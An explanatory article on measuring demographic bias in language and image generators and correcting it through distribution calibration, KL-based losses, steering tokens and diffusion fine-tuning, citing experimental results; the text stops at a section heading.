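# Reducing demographic bias in generative models by distribution calibration, rejection sampling and human-feedback training

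## What demographic bias in generated text and images is, and how it is measured

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large body of text or images and produces new examples. Large language models write text, and text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Demographic bias is a systematic difference in how often, or in what way, a model's outputs show people of different groups, such as women and men or people of different races. This bias can also affect what viewers believe about real groups. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the make-up of those groups.

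Much of the bias starts in the training data, and training can then exaggerate it. The same survey mentions an image model that showed women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, although women made up 25% of the training set.

A language model asked for a story about a lawyer could write many different ones. For each prompt x, the model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y, and it generates a story by drawing one y at random according to those probabilities. A single story with a male lawyer is therefore not evidence of bias, but 82 such stories in a hundred would be considerable evidence. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about images, that fairness is a property of the output distribution and not of any single image.

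### Distributional bias and portrayal bias

Distributional bias is a gap between how often each group appears over many outputs and a stated target. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) reports that only 18% of the children's stories about a lawyer written by Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-IT featured a woman. Balestrio (2026) studied images in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generating 3,200 pictures from four prompts that name no group, such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) produced women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 71% of the time. Labelling software classified about 96% of the people in both sets as White.

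Portrayal bias is a difference in how a model describes, depicts or judges groups when they appear. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators with prompts that named a racial, ethnic or national group and never mentioned looks. They then scored the faces with neural networks trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, all 27 generators gave faces prompted as White higher average scores than faces prompted as Black or Nigerian. Because the prompts specified the group, differences in how often each group appeared can't explain this gap.

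The scoring networks are themselves somewhat biased towards White faces. On photographs of real people, the White–Black gap was 0.23 standard deviations under one measure and 0.38 under the other. On generated faces, the gaps were 0.61 and 0.74, so the generators seem to add considerable bias of their own.

Portrayal bias in text often takes the form of a judgement. Alvero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models responded more negatively to African American English and made more negative judgements about its speakers' employment and criminality.

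The two kinds of bias can overlap. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues describe an image model that drew dark-skinned people for the prompt "a person stealing". This is distributional bias when judged by the count of faces for that prompt, and portrayal bias when judged by the roles each group receives. The survey uses the terms "representation bias" and "stereotyping bias", and classifies this case as stereotyping.

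Researchers also distinguish explicit from implicit bias. Explicit bias appears when a prompt names a group or asks about it directly, as in a request to compare Black and White job applicants. Implicit bias appears through indirect cues such as dialect or word association. The dialect result is implicit because the prompts didn't state the speaker's race. Implicit bias also appears in images. Balestrio cites an association test in which the image generator Stable Diffusion linked lighter skin with pleasant concepts.

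### Targets, classifiers and scores

Measuring distributional bias requires a target distribution, the share of outputs that each group ought to have. Most studies choose either equal shares or real-world shares from a census or labour survey, but measurement cannot determine which is right. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, give examples for each. A user may want a model to reflect the fact that men hold about 96% of construction and extraction jobs in the United States, while the writer of a school text may want an even split regardless of the statistics. The choice of target can change whether a group counts as underrepresented or overrepresented. If 20% of the construction workers a model generates are women, their share is 30 percentage points below an even split but 16 points above the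 labour figure.

Measuring bias also requires an attribute classifier, a model that labels each output with a group. For images, the classifier may be a model trained on faces, such as FairFace or DeepFace, or a general vision model that answers questions about a picture. If the classifier puts nᵢ of N outputs in group i, the estimated share of that group is p̂ᵢ = nᵢ / N. Any classification errors carry over into this estimate.

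Take the lawyer stories with an even target, and treat the other 82% as stories about men. The mean absolute error (MAE), which Jiang and colleagues use, averages the gap between the observed share p̂ᵢ and the target share tᵢ over the k groups:

MAE = (1/k) Σ |p̂ᵢ − tᵢ| = (|0.18 − 0.50| + |0.82 − 0.50|) / 2 = 0.32

Total variation distance takes half the sum of the same gaps, whatever the number of groups:

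TV = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − tᵢ| = ½ (0.32 + 0.32) = 0.32

It is the smallest fraction of outputs that would have to change group to meet the target, which here is 32 stories in every hundred.

The Fairness Score, which Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, adopted from earlier work by Teo and colleagues, runs the other way, from 0 when only one group appears to 1 when all k groups appear equally often:

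F = 1 − Σ |p̂ᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k)) = 1 − 0.64 / 1 = 0.36

With two groups, the score is twice the smaller share. The score's target is always an equal split, whereas MAE and total variation can be calculated for any target. If the target were instead 41% women, their share of US attorneys in 2024, both measures would fall from 0.32 to 0.23.

Other scores use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Entropy divided by its maximum also runs from 0 to 1, but its values are not directly comparable with those of the other scores. One example is the racial labels in GPT Image 1.5's output, where Balestrio reports five categories, with 97% of images in one.

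| Measure, with equal shares as target | Lawyer stories (two groups, 18% and 82%) | GPT Image 1.5 (five groups, 97% White) | If only one group ever appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.50 with two groups, 0.32 with five |
| Total variation distance | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.50 with two groups, 0.80 with five |
| Fairness Score | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0 |

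An MAE of 0.31 is close to the worst possible value for five groups, even though the two cases look equally bad by MAE. An MAE therefore means little without the number of groups.

### KL divergence

These scores compare the model with the target. Correcting the model raises a second question: how far has the correction moved it from the base model, the model as it was before? The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a corrected model p and a base model q it is

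D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: draw outputs from the corrected model, ask of each how much likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero only if nothing has changed.

If a correction moves the lawyer stories from 18/82 to 50/50 and leaves the stories within each group unchanged, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.18) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.82), or about 0.26. This is the minimum for an even split, and a method that also alters the plots or the prose will have a higher divergence. The order of the two models affects the result, and swapping them gives 0.22. If the base model assigns a group a probability of zero, reweighting cannot add that group, and any model that does include it has an infinite divergence from the base model.

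### Sampling error

If the 18% came from 100 stories, its standard error would be √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100), or about 0.038. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate would then run from roughly 10% to 26%. This interval is wide, but it excludes both an even split and the 41%. Halving the standard error would take 400 stories.

A perfectly balanced model will also usually score above zero by chance. If it writes 100 stories, it will rarely produce exactly 50 about women, and its MAE will average about 0.04, so a corrected model that scores 0.04 on 100 outputs may have no bias left.

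Small samples are common. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) sampled about 25 images per model for each type of job. For jobs with no strong gender stereotype, Runway's Gen-4 produced men 40% of the time, which a test on 25 images cannot distinguish from 50%. Nano Banana produced nobody whom the classifier labelled Black in 1,600 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

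Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues criticize many studies for measuring the distance from an ideal without setting how small a gap counts as fair. They cite one 2023 study that did set a tolerance, of five percentage points around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations met it. Checking whether a proportion is within five points of 50% takes nearly 400 images per occupation, several times what most audits collect.

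### What the scores miss

A model can match its target proportions exactly and still treat groups very differently. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) demonstrates this artificially with sets of face images in which the ratio of men to women already matches the target. Adding heavy noise to only the men's images doesn't change the ratio, and the quality score for the whole set is close to that of a set with mild noise on every image. The difference in quality shows up only when the men's and women's images are scored separately. The head counts would also have missed the attractiveness gap that Alvero and colleagues found.

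Balanced totals can also hide skewed combinations. A generator that produces only White men and Black women, in equal numbers, is perfectly balanced by gender and by race but never shows a Black man or a White woman. Its Fairness Score is 1 for gender or race alone, but 0.33 over the four combinations. Real models show a milder version of this skew. Onoda and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image model, was already close to even on gender across 200 occupations, but scored only 0.42 to 0.53 over ten combinations of race and gender, depending on which of three classifiers labelled the images.

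An audit that pools images across prompts before scoring them can similarly pass a model that stereotypes nearly every job. Contreras reports that Gen-4 produced men in 96% of images for stereotypically male jobs and in 4% for stereotypically female ones, but in 47% of images overall. Its Fairness Score is 0.93 when the images are pooled, and 0.32 when each type of job is scored separately and the scores are averaged.

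The wording of a prompt can strongly affect the measured bias. In Balestrio's test, GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone". The *HoloFair* benchmark (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing the diversity of an image model's output under neutral prompts with its diversity under prompts that add a trait such as "professional", "poor" or "aggressive". Of the eight models tested, SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion, was the most diverse under neutral prompts, with an entropy-based score of 0.82. On its hardest trait prompts, its score fell to 0.29, the second worst of the eight.

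The classifier also lacks labels for some people. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, found that only 6 of 36 papers looked beyond two genders. They also point out that a generated figure has no gender identity, so the labels record only perceived gender. Racial categories leave people out too. The five that Onoda and colleagues use don't include Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people, so a model could stop depicting them without getting a worse score.

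### How skewed current models are

Contreras, whose company makes the testing software, gave 13 commercial image models the same 75 job prompts in mid-2025. Men appeared in 93% of images for stereotypically male jobs, 68% for jobs without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for stereotypically female jobs. The corresponding shares in US labour data were 81%, 50% and 17%. The models followed the stereotypes and also overrepresented men relative to the labour data in all three types of job. Results varied widely between models, and only Amazon's Nova Canvas showed no significant difference between male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs.

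Newer models are not reliably less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images per occupation and model. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share in US labour data. Women hold 48% of scientists' jobs in that data, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men. Balestrio's figures, from January 2026, show that a commercial model can also overrepresent women. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2, so these figures may no longer describe its current product.

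Jiang and colleagues ran four small open language models from the Qwen and Llama families 100 times per occupation. Measured against an even gender split, the mean absolute error (MAE) was between 0.25 and 0.36, which corresponds to a typical split between 75/25 and 86/14. Three of the four models came much closer to real labour statistics, with an MAE of 0.13 to 0.18, so part of their skew reflects real differences in employment. The results for race were worse. One Qwen model scored 0.319 across five racial categories, where the worst possible score is 0.32, so it must have given nearly everyone in a given occupation the same race. These figures may not carry over to the largest models.

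### Three ways to correct the bias

Distribution calibration changes a model so that each group's share of its outputs matches the target. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates more outputs than the user needs, and keeps each with a probability chosen so that the kept outputs match the target. Human-feedback training fine-tunes the model on records of which outputs people preferred, in the hope that raters will rate biased ones lower.

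Which of these methods a person can use depends largely on their access to the model. The calibration algorithms of Smith, Diamant and Trippe need the probability that the model assigns to each output, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the developer, or someone with a downloadable copy, has those. Some calibration methods for image generators leave the weights unchanged and steer the image as it is generated, but they still need access to the model's internals. Human-feedback training changes the weights, so it needs access to them too. Rejection sampling needs only the finished outputs and an attribute classifier, so a customer of a closed commercial service can use it without the provider's help.

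## Calibrating a language model's outputs to a target distribution

Many models can meet a given target distribution, and distribution calibration picks the one closest to the base model in KL divergence. The aim is to change the group shares and as little else as possible, because the base model already writes well. Without this constraint, a useless model could meet an even gender target exactly, for example by alternating between two fixed stories, one about a female lawyer and one about a male lawyer.

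### The tilted distribution

Take one fixed prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the base model assigns to a story x. Let h(x) be 1 if the lawyer in the story is a woman and 0 if the lawyer is a man, so that the average of h over many stories is the women's share. With a target share t, the problem is to

minimize D(q ‖ p) over all distributions q with E_q[h(x)] = t,

where E_q[h(x)] is the average of h over stories from q.

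Part of this divergence comes from the group shares, and the rest comes from changes inside each group. If the base model's share of women is s, then

D(q ‖ p) = t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) + t·D_w + (1 − t)·D_m.

Here D_w is the divergence between q and p among the stories about women, and D_m is the divergence among those about men. The target fixes the two logarithmic terms. D_w and D_m can't be negative, and they are zero when q keeps p's relative probabilities for the stories within each group. The best q therefore multiplies p's probability for every story about a woman by one constant and for every story about a man by another.

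In the lawyer example, 18% of the stories are about women and the target is 50%, so the correction multiplies the probability of each story about a woman by 0.50/0.18 = 2.78 and each story about a man by 0.50/0.82 = 0.61. If one story about a woman was twice as likely as another before the correction, it still is afterwards.

The usual way to write this solution is as a tilted distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(α·h(x)) / Z

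The number α sets the strength of the tilt, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With two groups, α has a simple formula:

α = ln[ t(1 − s) / ((1 − t)s) ]

For the lawyers, α = ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52. The exponential multiplies the weight of women's stories by 4.56 and leaves the weight of men's stories unchanged, so the total is Z = 0.18 × 4.56 + 0.82 = 1.64. Dividing by Z gives the same constants as before, 2.78 and 0.61. The KL divergence is αt − ln Z = 0.758 − 0.495, or about 0.26 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The real-world target of 41% women would need an α of only 1.15 and give a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats.

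The cost rises as the group gets rarer. The table shows what an even target requires from different starting points.

| Group's share in the base model | α | Weight on the group's outputs | KL cost in nats | Outputs showing the group in a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.52 | 2.78 | 0.26 | 11.5 |
| 7.4% | 2.53 | 6.76 | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 50 | 1.61 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 500 | 2.76 | 0.06 |

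The same form works for several targets at once. Each target has its own h and α, and the exponent becomes the sum α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … A developer could set one target for gender and another for race. Separate targets would not guarantee balanced combinations of gender and race, though, so a developer who wants to control the share of Black women would have to make that a target too.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, took this result from information theory and applied it to language models. They also give the extra cost of any other solution. If c is some other distribution that meets the target, then

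D(c ‖ p) = D(c ‖ p*) + D(p* ‖ p).

A model that meets the target for lawyers but is one nat from the tilted distribution is therefore 1.26 nats from the base model, which is one nat more than the target requires. So only the tilted distribution meets the target with the minimum change from the base model.

The tilt does not reduce portrayal bias. If most of the base model's female lawyers were timid and most of its male lawyers brave, the same would be true of the calibrated model's lawyers, and timid female lawyers would appear 2.78 times as often as in the base model's outputs.

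### Training a model to follow the tilt

The formula gives a weight for each complete story, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The formula doesn't directly give the probability of the next token, so a developer who knows α still can't sample from the tilted distribution efficiently. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to imitate that distribution.

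Their method has two stages. They first sample a large set of texts from the base model, label each one, and search for the α at which the weighted sample meets the target. Then they train the copy. At each step they draw texts from a sampling model, which at the start is the base model itself, and give each text the weight

w(x) = p(x) exp(α·h(x)) / q(x),

where q(x) is its probability under the sampling model. An update raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight. In the lawyer example, a story about a woman would at first push on the model 4.56 times as hard as a story about a man. Whenever the trained copy gets closer to the tilted distribution than the current sampling model is, it takes over the sampling. This speeds up training, because texts from a nearby model have more even weights.

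Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that wrote short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Of its biographies, 7.4% were about women. Training it towards an even split raised the share to about 36%, roughly two thirds of the way to 50%.

Another experiment set targets for four professions at once, and the method did better at reducing shares than at raising them. Business fell from 10.9% to 10.2% and sports from 19.5% to 11.9%, both close to their targets of 10%. Science rose from 1.5% to only about 20%, against a target of 40%. Art, with the same target, reached 31.6%. The hardest combination required all biographies to be about scientists and half to be about women. Of the resulting biographies, 75% were about scientists and 29% were about women.

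How often a feature appears doesn't fully show whether training worked. In their paper on *disco*, a software toolkit for this family of methods, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) trained GPT-2 to use the word "amazing" in every text. They kept the total number of samples constant and varied how many went into each update. Models trained with small batches used the word reasonably often but ended up very far from the tilted distribution, which suggests that their writing had degraded. With the largest batch, 57% of texts contained the word and the divergence was 1.47 nats. Discarding about nine in ten of that model's outputs raised the share to 100% and reduced the divergence to 0.08 nats, so filtering can make up for incomplete training but requires more computation.

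The toolkit also extends the method to models that answer prompts, using a single α for all prompts and requiring the target to hold on average across them. Suppose the target is 50% women, and users ask for engineers and nurses equally often. If 10% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses a model describes are women, the average already meets the target, so α is zero and training changes nothing. To avoid this, a developer has to define a separate feature, with its own target, for each profession.

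### The reward and relax losses

Smith and colleagues, the Stanford group whose lawyer figures appear above, set a separate target for each profession from the start. They offer two training methods, only one of which requires the developer to work out α first. Both train the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible.

For the reward loss, the developer estimates α from base-model samples, as Khalifa and colleagues do, and then minimizes

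L_reward = D(p_θ ‖ p) − E[α·h(x)],

where p_θ is the model in training and the average is over its own outputs. In the lawyer example, every story about a woman earns a reward of 1.52 and every story about a man earns nothing. One might expect this to produce nothing but women. The KL term prevents it, because each further increase in the women's share costs more divergence than the last. At a share of 30%, a small increase adds less to the divergence than it earns in reward, so the share keeps rising. At exactly 50% the two balance, and beyond that point the divergence costs more.

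Kruszewski and colleagues explain that the ideal result of human-feedback training with a KL penalty is also a tilted distribution, p(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r is a score that imitates human ratings and β is the strength of the penalty. Calibration uses a reward chosen so that the optimum matches a stated share, whereas a reward based on human ratings may produce any share.

The relax loss does without α:

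L_relax = (E[h(x)] − t)² + λ D(p_θ ‖ p)

The loss is the squared gap between the model's current share and the target, plus λ times the model's distance from the base model. For any λ above zero, the loss is lowest a little short of the target, because the last bit of correction reduces the squared gap by less than it increases the distance term. For the lawyer stories, the best share of women is about 44% when λ is 0.1 and 49% when λ is 0.01. The developer normally has to try several values of λ.

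Both losses use a similar training step. The current model writes a batch of stories, and a detector labels each one. The update then raises the probability of stories that would move the shares towards the target and lowers the probability of the others. Because the update uses only the detector's labels, the detector can be any program, even one that just checks for first names on a list.

The relax loss needs a correction for sampling error, which makes the squared gap in a batch average above zero even for a perfectly balanced model. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess, calculated from the spread of the labels within the batch.

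### Results on children's stories

Their main language test used Gemma-2-9B-IT and eight professions: doctor, lawyer, teacher, pilot, chef, scientist, nurse and artist. They prompted the model to write a very simple story that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named", changing the profession each time. They also instructed it to use male and female characters with roughly equal probability. That instruction reduced the gender imbalance but left much of it for calibration to correct.

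The detector used a short set of rules. It looked for "he" or "she" at the start of the second sentence and, if it found neither, for a title or a recognizable first name in the opening sentence. It scored a woman as +1, a man as −1 and an unclear case as 0, with a target average of zero for each profession. Under this scoring, the ideal tilt makes unclear stories more common. If a model wrote 80% men, 15% women and 5% unclear, the closest balanced distribution would have nearly 7% unclear.

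Smith and colleagues adjusted about 110 million added weights and kept the original nine billion fixed. Training took only six hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Each of the 200 steps used 64 new stories per profession, for a total of about 100,000 stories over the whole run.

Imbalance here is the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their sum, averaged over the eight professions. Khalifa's method, rerun with the same α and batch size, reduced it by about 81%. The reward loss did slightly better, and the relax loss reduced it by up to 94%. An 81% reduction would turn an 18/82 split into 44/56, and a 94% reduction would turn it into 48/52.

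The relax loss moved the model further from the base model than the other two losses. Even with its weakest penalty, the divergence summed over both directions was under 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token. Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in sample stories from before and after calibration. But these are stories for three-year-olds of at most 200 tokens, so they are weak evidence about subtler damage.

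Developers can't calibrate a model on every prompt users will write, so it matters whether the correction carries over to new prompts. Smith and colleagues tested six professions outside the training set (sheriff, judge, accountant, dancer, athlete and baker). Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Training may have partly taught the model a general shift in one direction, which would make professions with the usual skew more balanced and those with little skew or the opposite skew less balanced. Two failures in six is a high rate, so a developer would have to audit professions outside the training set before claiming that a model was balanced.

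### Rare groups and many targets

With real language models, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the method or the setting, so Smith and colleagues also ran simulations in which they could calculate the ideal answer. Their toy model generates numbers that cluster around two values, with each cluster representing a group.

The goal in one simulation was to halve a rare cluster's share of outputs, using batches of 100. Both losses removed 80% to 90% of the error when the cluster began at 1% of outputs, and about half when it began at 0.1%.

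Balancing a model usually means raising the share of a rare group, and another simulation tested this with a target share of 80%. Both losses succeeded from starting shares as low as 0.1%. From 0.1%, the tuned model's KL divergence from the original was about 5 nats, the theoretical minimum for so large a change. Below 0.1%, the reward loss didn't change the model at all, while the relax loss sometimes nearly reached the target and sometimes had no effect, depending on the random seed.

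This happens because, at a share of 0.1%, only about one batch in ten contains an example, and the model can't learn to produce more of them from a batch that has none. Once the share begins to rise, examples appear more often and training speeds up. Larger batches would probably lower the limit.

α is also harder to estimate when a group is rare. With N samples and a base share of s, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(N·s(1 − s)). For the lawyer stories with 2,000 samples, this is 0.06, which would put the final share off by about 1.5 percentage points. If a group's base share were 0.1%, 2,000 samples would contain two examples of it on average. About 14% of the time they would contain none, and α would have no finite estimate.

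The two losses differ more in how many targets they can handle. When Smith and colleagues imposed up to 1,000 targets at once, the relax loss still removed most of the error, although the unnecessary divergence grew in step with the number of targets. The reward loss worked well with fewer than ten targets and usually failed with more than 30. It failed because estimating α requires a reweighting of the sampled outputs that meets every target at once, and with more than 30 targets, there was usually no such reweighting for a sample of 100,000.

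Ten combinations of race and gender need nine targets, since the last share follows from the others. Splitting each combination into four age bands would require 39 targets, which is too many for the reward loss. Smith and colleagues still recommend trying the reward loss first when computing time is limited, because it has no λ to tune. The relax loss was more reliable overall, including on an image generator whose balance the reward loss failed to improve.

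### Steering tokens

All of these methods work on finished texts and must estimate the group shares by sampling. Jiang and colleagues move the choice of group to the start of the answer, where they can read each group's probability directly. They assign one token to each group and train the model to begin every answer with one of these tokens. The model draws a group token at random and then writes an answer to match.

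The calibration loss is the KL divergence of the model's probabilities for these tokens from the target shares. If the model gives the token for women a probability of 0.18 and the target is 0.50, training can correct the gap without generating any stories. Rare groups pose no special problem at this stage, because even a token with a probability of 0.1% produces a clear error signal every time the loss is computed. The difficulty comes in the next stage, where the generated text has to match the group the token names.

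To make the text match the token, Jiang and colleagues add Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that labels single outputs as desirable or undesirable. The desirable examples are answers that follow their own group's token, in numbers that match the target. Each undesirable example consists of a different group's token and an answer for that group.

The experiment compared the full method with five alternatives, including no correction, on 25 British and 14 American occupations, with 100 answers per occupation. The main test was a direct question, such as "What is the gender of the [occupation]", in many wordings. The table gives the mean absolute error for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better. The "even" target is equal gender shares, and the "real" target is the gender shares in labour statistics.

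| Method | Gender, even (UK / US) | Gender, real (UK / US) | Race, even | Mood, even | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.308 / 0.306 | 0.132 / 0.130 | 0.319 | 0.405 | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.331 / 0.409 | 0.209 / 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.444 | 0.311 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.080 / 0.051 | 0.144 / 0.247 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.193 / 0.177 | 0.264 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
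| Steering tokens | 0.046 / 0.061 | 0.093 / 0.086 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.085 |

Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error. When the prompt called for an even spread of positive, negative and neutral moods, the error was 0.444, the maximum for three groups, so every answer for a given occupation had the same mood. The model writes each answer without access to the others, so to follow the instruction it would have to choose a mood at random each time. Instead, it seems to give the same mood each time. A vaguer instruction to follow real-world statistics, the only alternative not in the table, also raised the error, to 0.260 for British occupations and 0.195 for American ones.

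Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a dataset with the target shares, matched even gender targets about as well as steering tokens did. On Llama-3.1-8B it did better, with errors of 0.052 and 0.049 against 0.076 and 0.091. Chance alone produces an error of about 0.04 on 100 answers, so there was little room left for improvement. A developer who only wants an even gender split in short answers may not need a more elaborate method. Fine-tuning was less dependable when the targets were real-world shares, and it nearly doubled Qwen's error for American occupations.

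Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had an error of 0.500 on both even gender targets for all four models in the study. An error of 0.500 means that all 100 answers for an occupation named the same gender. The training pairs didn't favour either gender overall, since answers naming men were preferred half of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the one-sided answers to DPO's tendency to converge on a single best answer.

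They also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without the calibration loss, Qwen2.5-7B's error on the even British target rose from 0.05 to 0.50. Without KTO, it was 0.04, but the error on real American shares rose from 0.09 to 0.28. Replacing KTO with DPO produced errors of 0.50 on some targets, even with the calibration loss. Most of the benefit for even targets therefore seems to come from calibrating the token.

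The correction carried over to new occupations better than the Gemma results might suggest. Jiang and colleagues trained on one country's occupations and tested on the other's, which were mostly different. Qwen2.5-7B's errors were 0.078 for real shares and 0.050 for even ones. The two Llama models had larger errors on even targets, 0.134 and 0.120, and supervised fine-tuning beat steering tokens for both models.

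Sampling settings can distort a calibrated model's output distribution. Many products use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model chooses the group with a single token, a temperature of 0.5 turns an 80/20 split into 94/6 but leaves a 50/50 split unchanged. A real-world target is therefore easier to distort than an even one. In tests on the smaller Qwen model, steering tokens kept the lowest error across a range of sampling settings on every dataset except the one with real American gender shares.

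### From short answers to full stories

Because people rarely ask a chatbot to state a worker's gender, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with short stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, and used a larger language model to label the main character. The improvements for gender nearly disappeared. On even targets, Qwen2.5-7B's error was 0.34 for British occupations and 0.38 for American ones, before and after calibration. None of the other methods did much better, and the other three models showed little or no improvement.

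Mood was easier to control. Steering tokens reduced its error from 0.42 to 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.30 to 0.13 on the smaller Qwen model.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Smith and colleagues removed most of the gender imbalance from stories by a model of similar size. The tasks also differed in how early the character's gender was settled, which probably matters. The Gemma prompt ended with "named", so the model usually settled the gender with the next word. A story about a day in the life of an electrician may not mention gender for several sentences, and by then the token at the start may have little influence.

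The training signals also differ. The relax and reward losses are computed on stories the model has just written, so training keeps adjusting the model until the characters themselves change. The steering-token loss is minimized once the token has the right probability, regardless of the rest of the story. The token closely matched the stated gender in short answers, but presumably did not in the stories. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same stories, the obvious way to settle the question.

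### Effects on general ability

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether calibration had damaged Qwen2.5-7B's other skills, and concluded that the effect was negligible. This looks right for mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, went from 81.4% to 81.1%. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is much less informative. The score stayed at 26.9%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the score had almost no room to fall and the test could not have detected any damage. The largest change was in following instructions, where the IFEval score fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each lowered it to 66.3%.

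## Calibrating image generators, by fine-tuning and during generation

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. To train one, a developer mixes real images with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the image, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, often over 20 to 40 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers for each token, and the network's cross-attention layers connect those tokens to regions of the image at every step. A bias correction can change the prompt, its embedding, the denoising steps or the weights.

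### Fine-tuning with target labels

Earlier methods that changed the weights, such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), modified the attention layers. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model with a loss computed on its finished images. Unlike the relax and reward losses, which need only a label for each output, this loss uses the classifier's gradient, which measures how a small change in the pixels would change the classifier's estimate. Training uses this gradient to adjust the weights.

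Each training step begins with a batch of images generated from one prompt, 24 of them when the target concerns gender. A face detector finds the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it shows a woman. The method then assigns labels that match the target distribution and require as little change as possible, a problem known as optimal transport. With two groups, this amounts to ranking the images by that probability. If 12 of the 24 must show women, the 12 highest-ranked images get that label.

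Even a perfectly balanced model rarely produces an exact 12/12 split, so Shen and colleagues do not require one. They work out how often each image would receive each label if the 24 labels were drawn at random from the target many times, and keep only labels that an image would receive at least 80% of the time. With an even target, the ten images at one end of the ranking get the label "woman", the ten at the other end get "man", and the four in the middle get none. If the base model generated only four women in the batch, about six images of men get the label "woman".

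The loss has three parts:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

L_align is the cross-entropy between the classifier's estimates and the target labels, so it is large when an image with the target label "woman" looks like a man. L_img penalizes differences from the picture that the original model makes from the same noise, and L_face penalizes faces that don't resemble any in a collection of real photographs. The weight on L_img depends on the image. In the gender experiment, it is 8 when the original picture already matches its target label. When it doesn't, the weight is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face, which has to change.

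Minimizing this loss in the ordinary way fails. In a test with a simpler loss, Shen and colleagues saw no improvement after 1,000 iterations. The reason is that each denoising step works on the output of the one before. If z_0 is the finished image in the model's compressed format and θ stands for the weights, the exact gradient is

dz_0/dθ = −Σ A_t B_t ∂ε_t/∂θ,

where ε_t is the noise prediction at step t, A_t is that step's weight in the final image, and B_t collects the effects that pass through all the later steps. B_t is a product of many terms and grows exponentially towards the noisiest steps, so those steps dominate the gradient and make it erratic. The remedy is to replace B_t with the identity matrix and A_t with 1. This treats each noisy image as a fixed input and counts the direct effect of every step equally. The result is no longer the true gradient, but the loss falls.

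### How well the fine-tuning works

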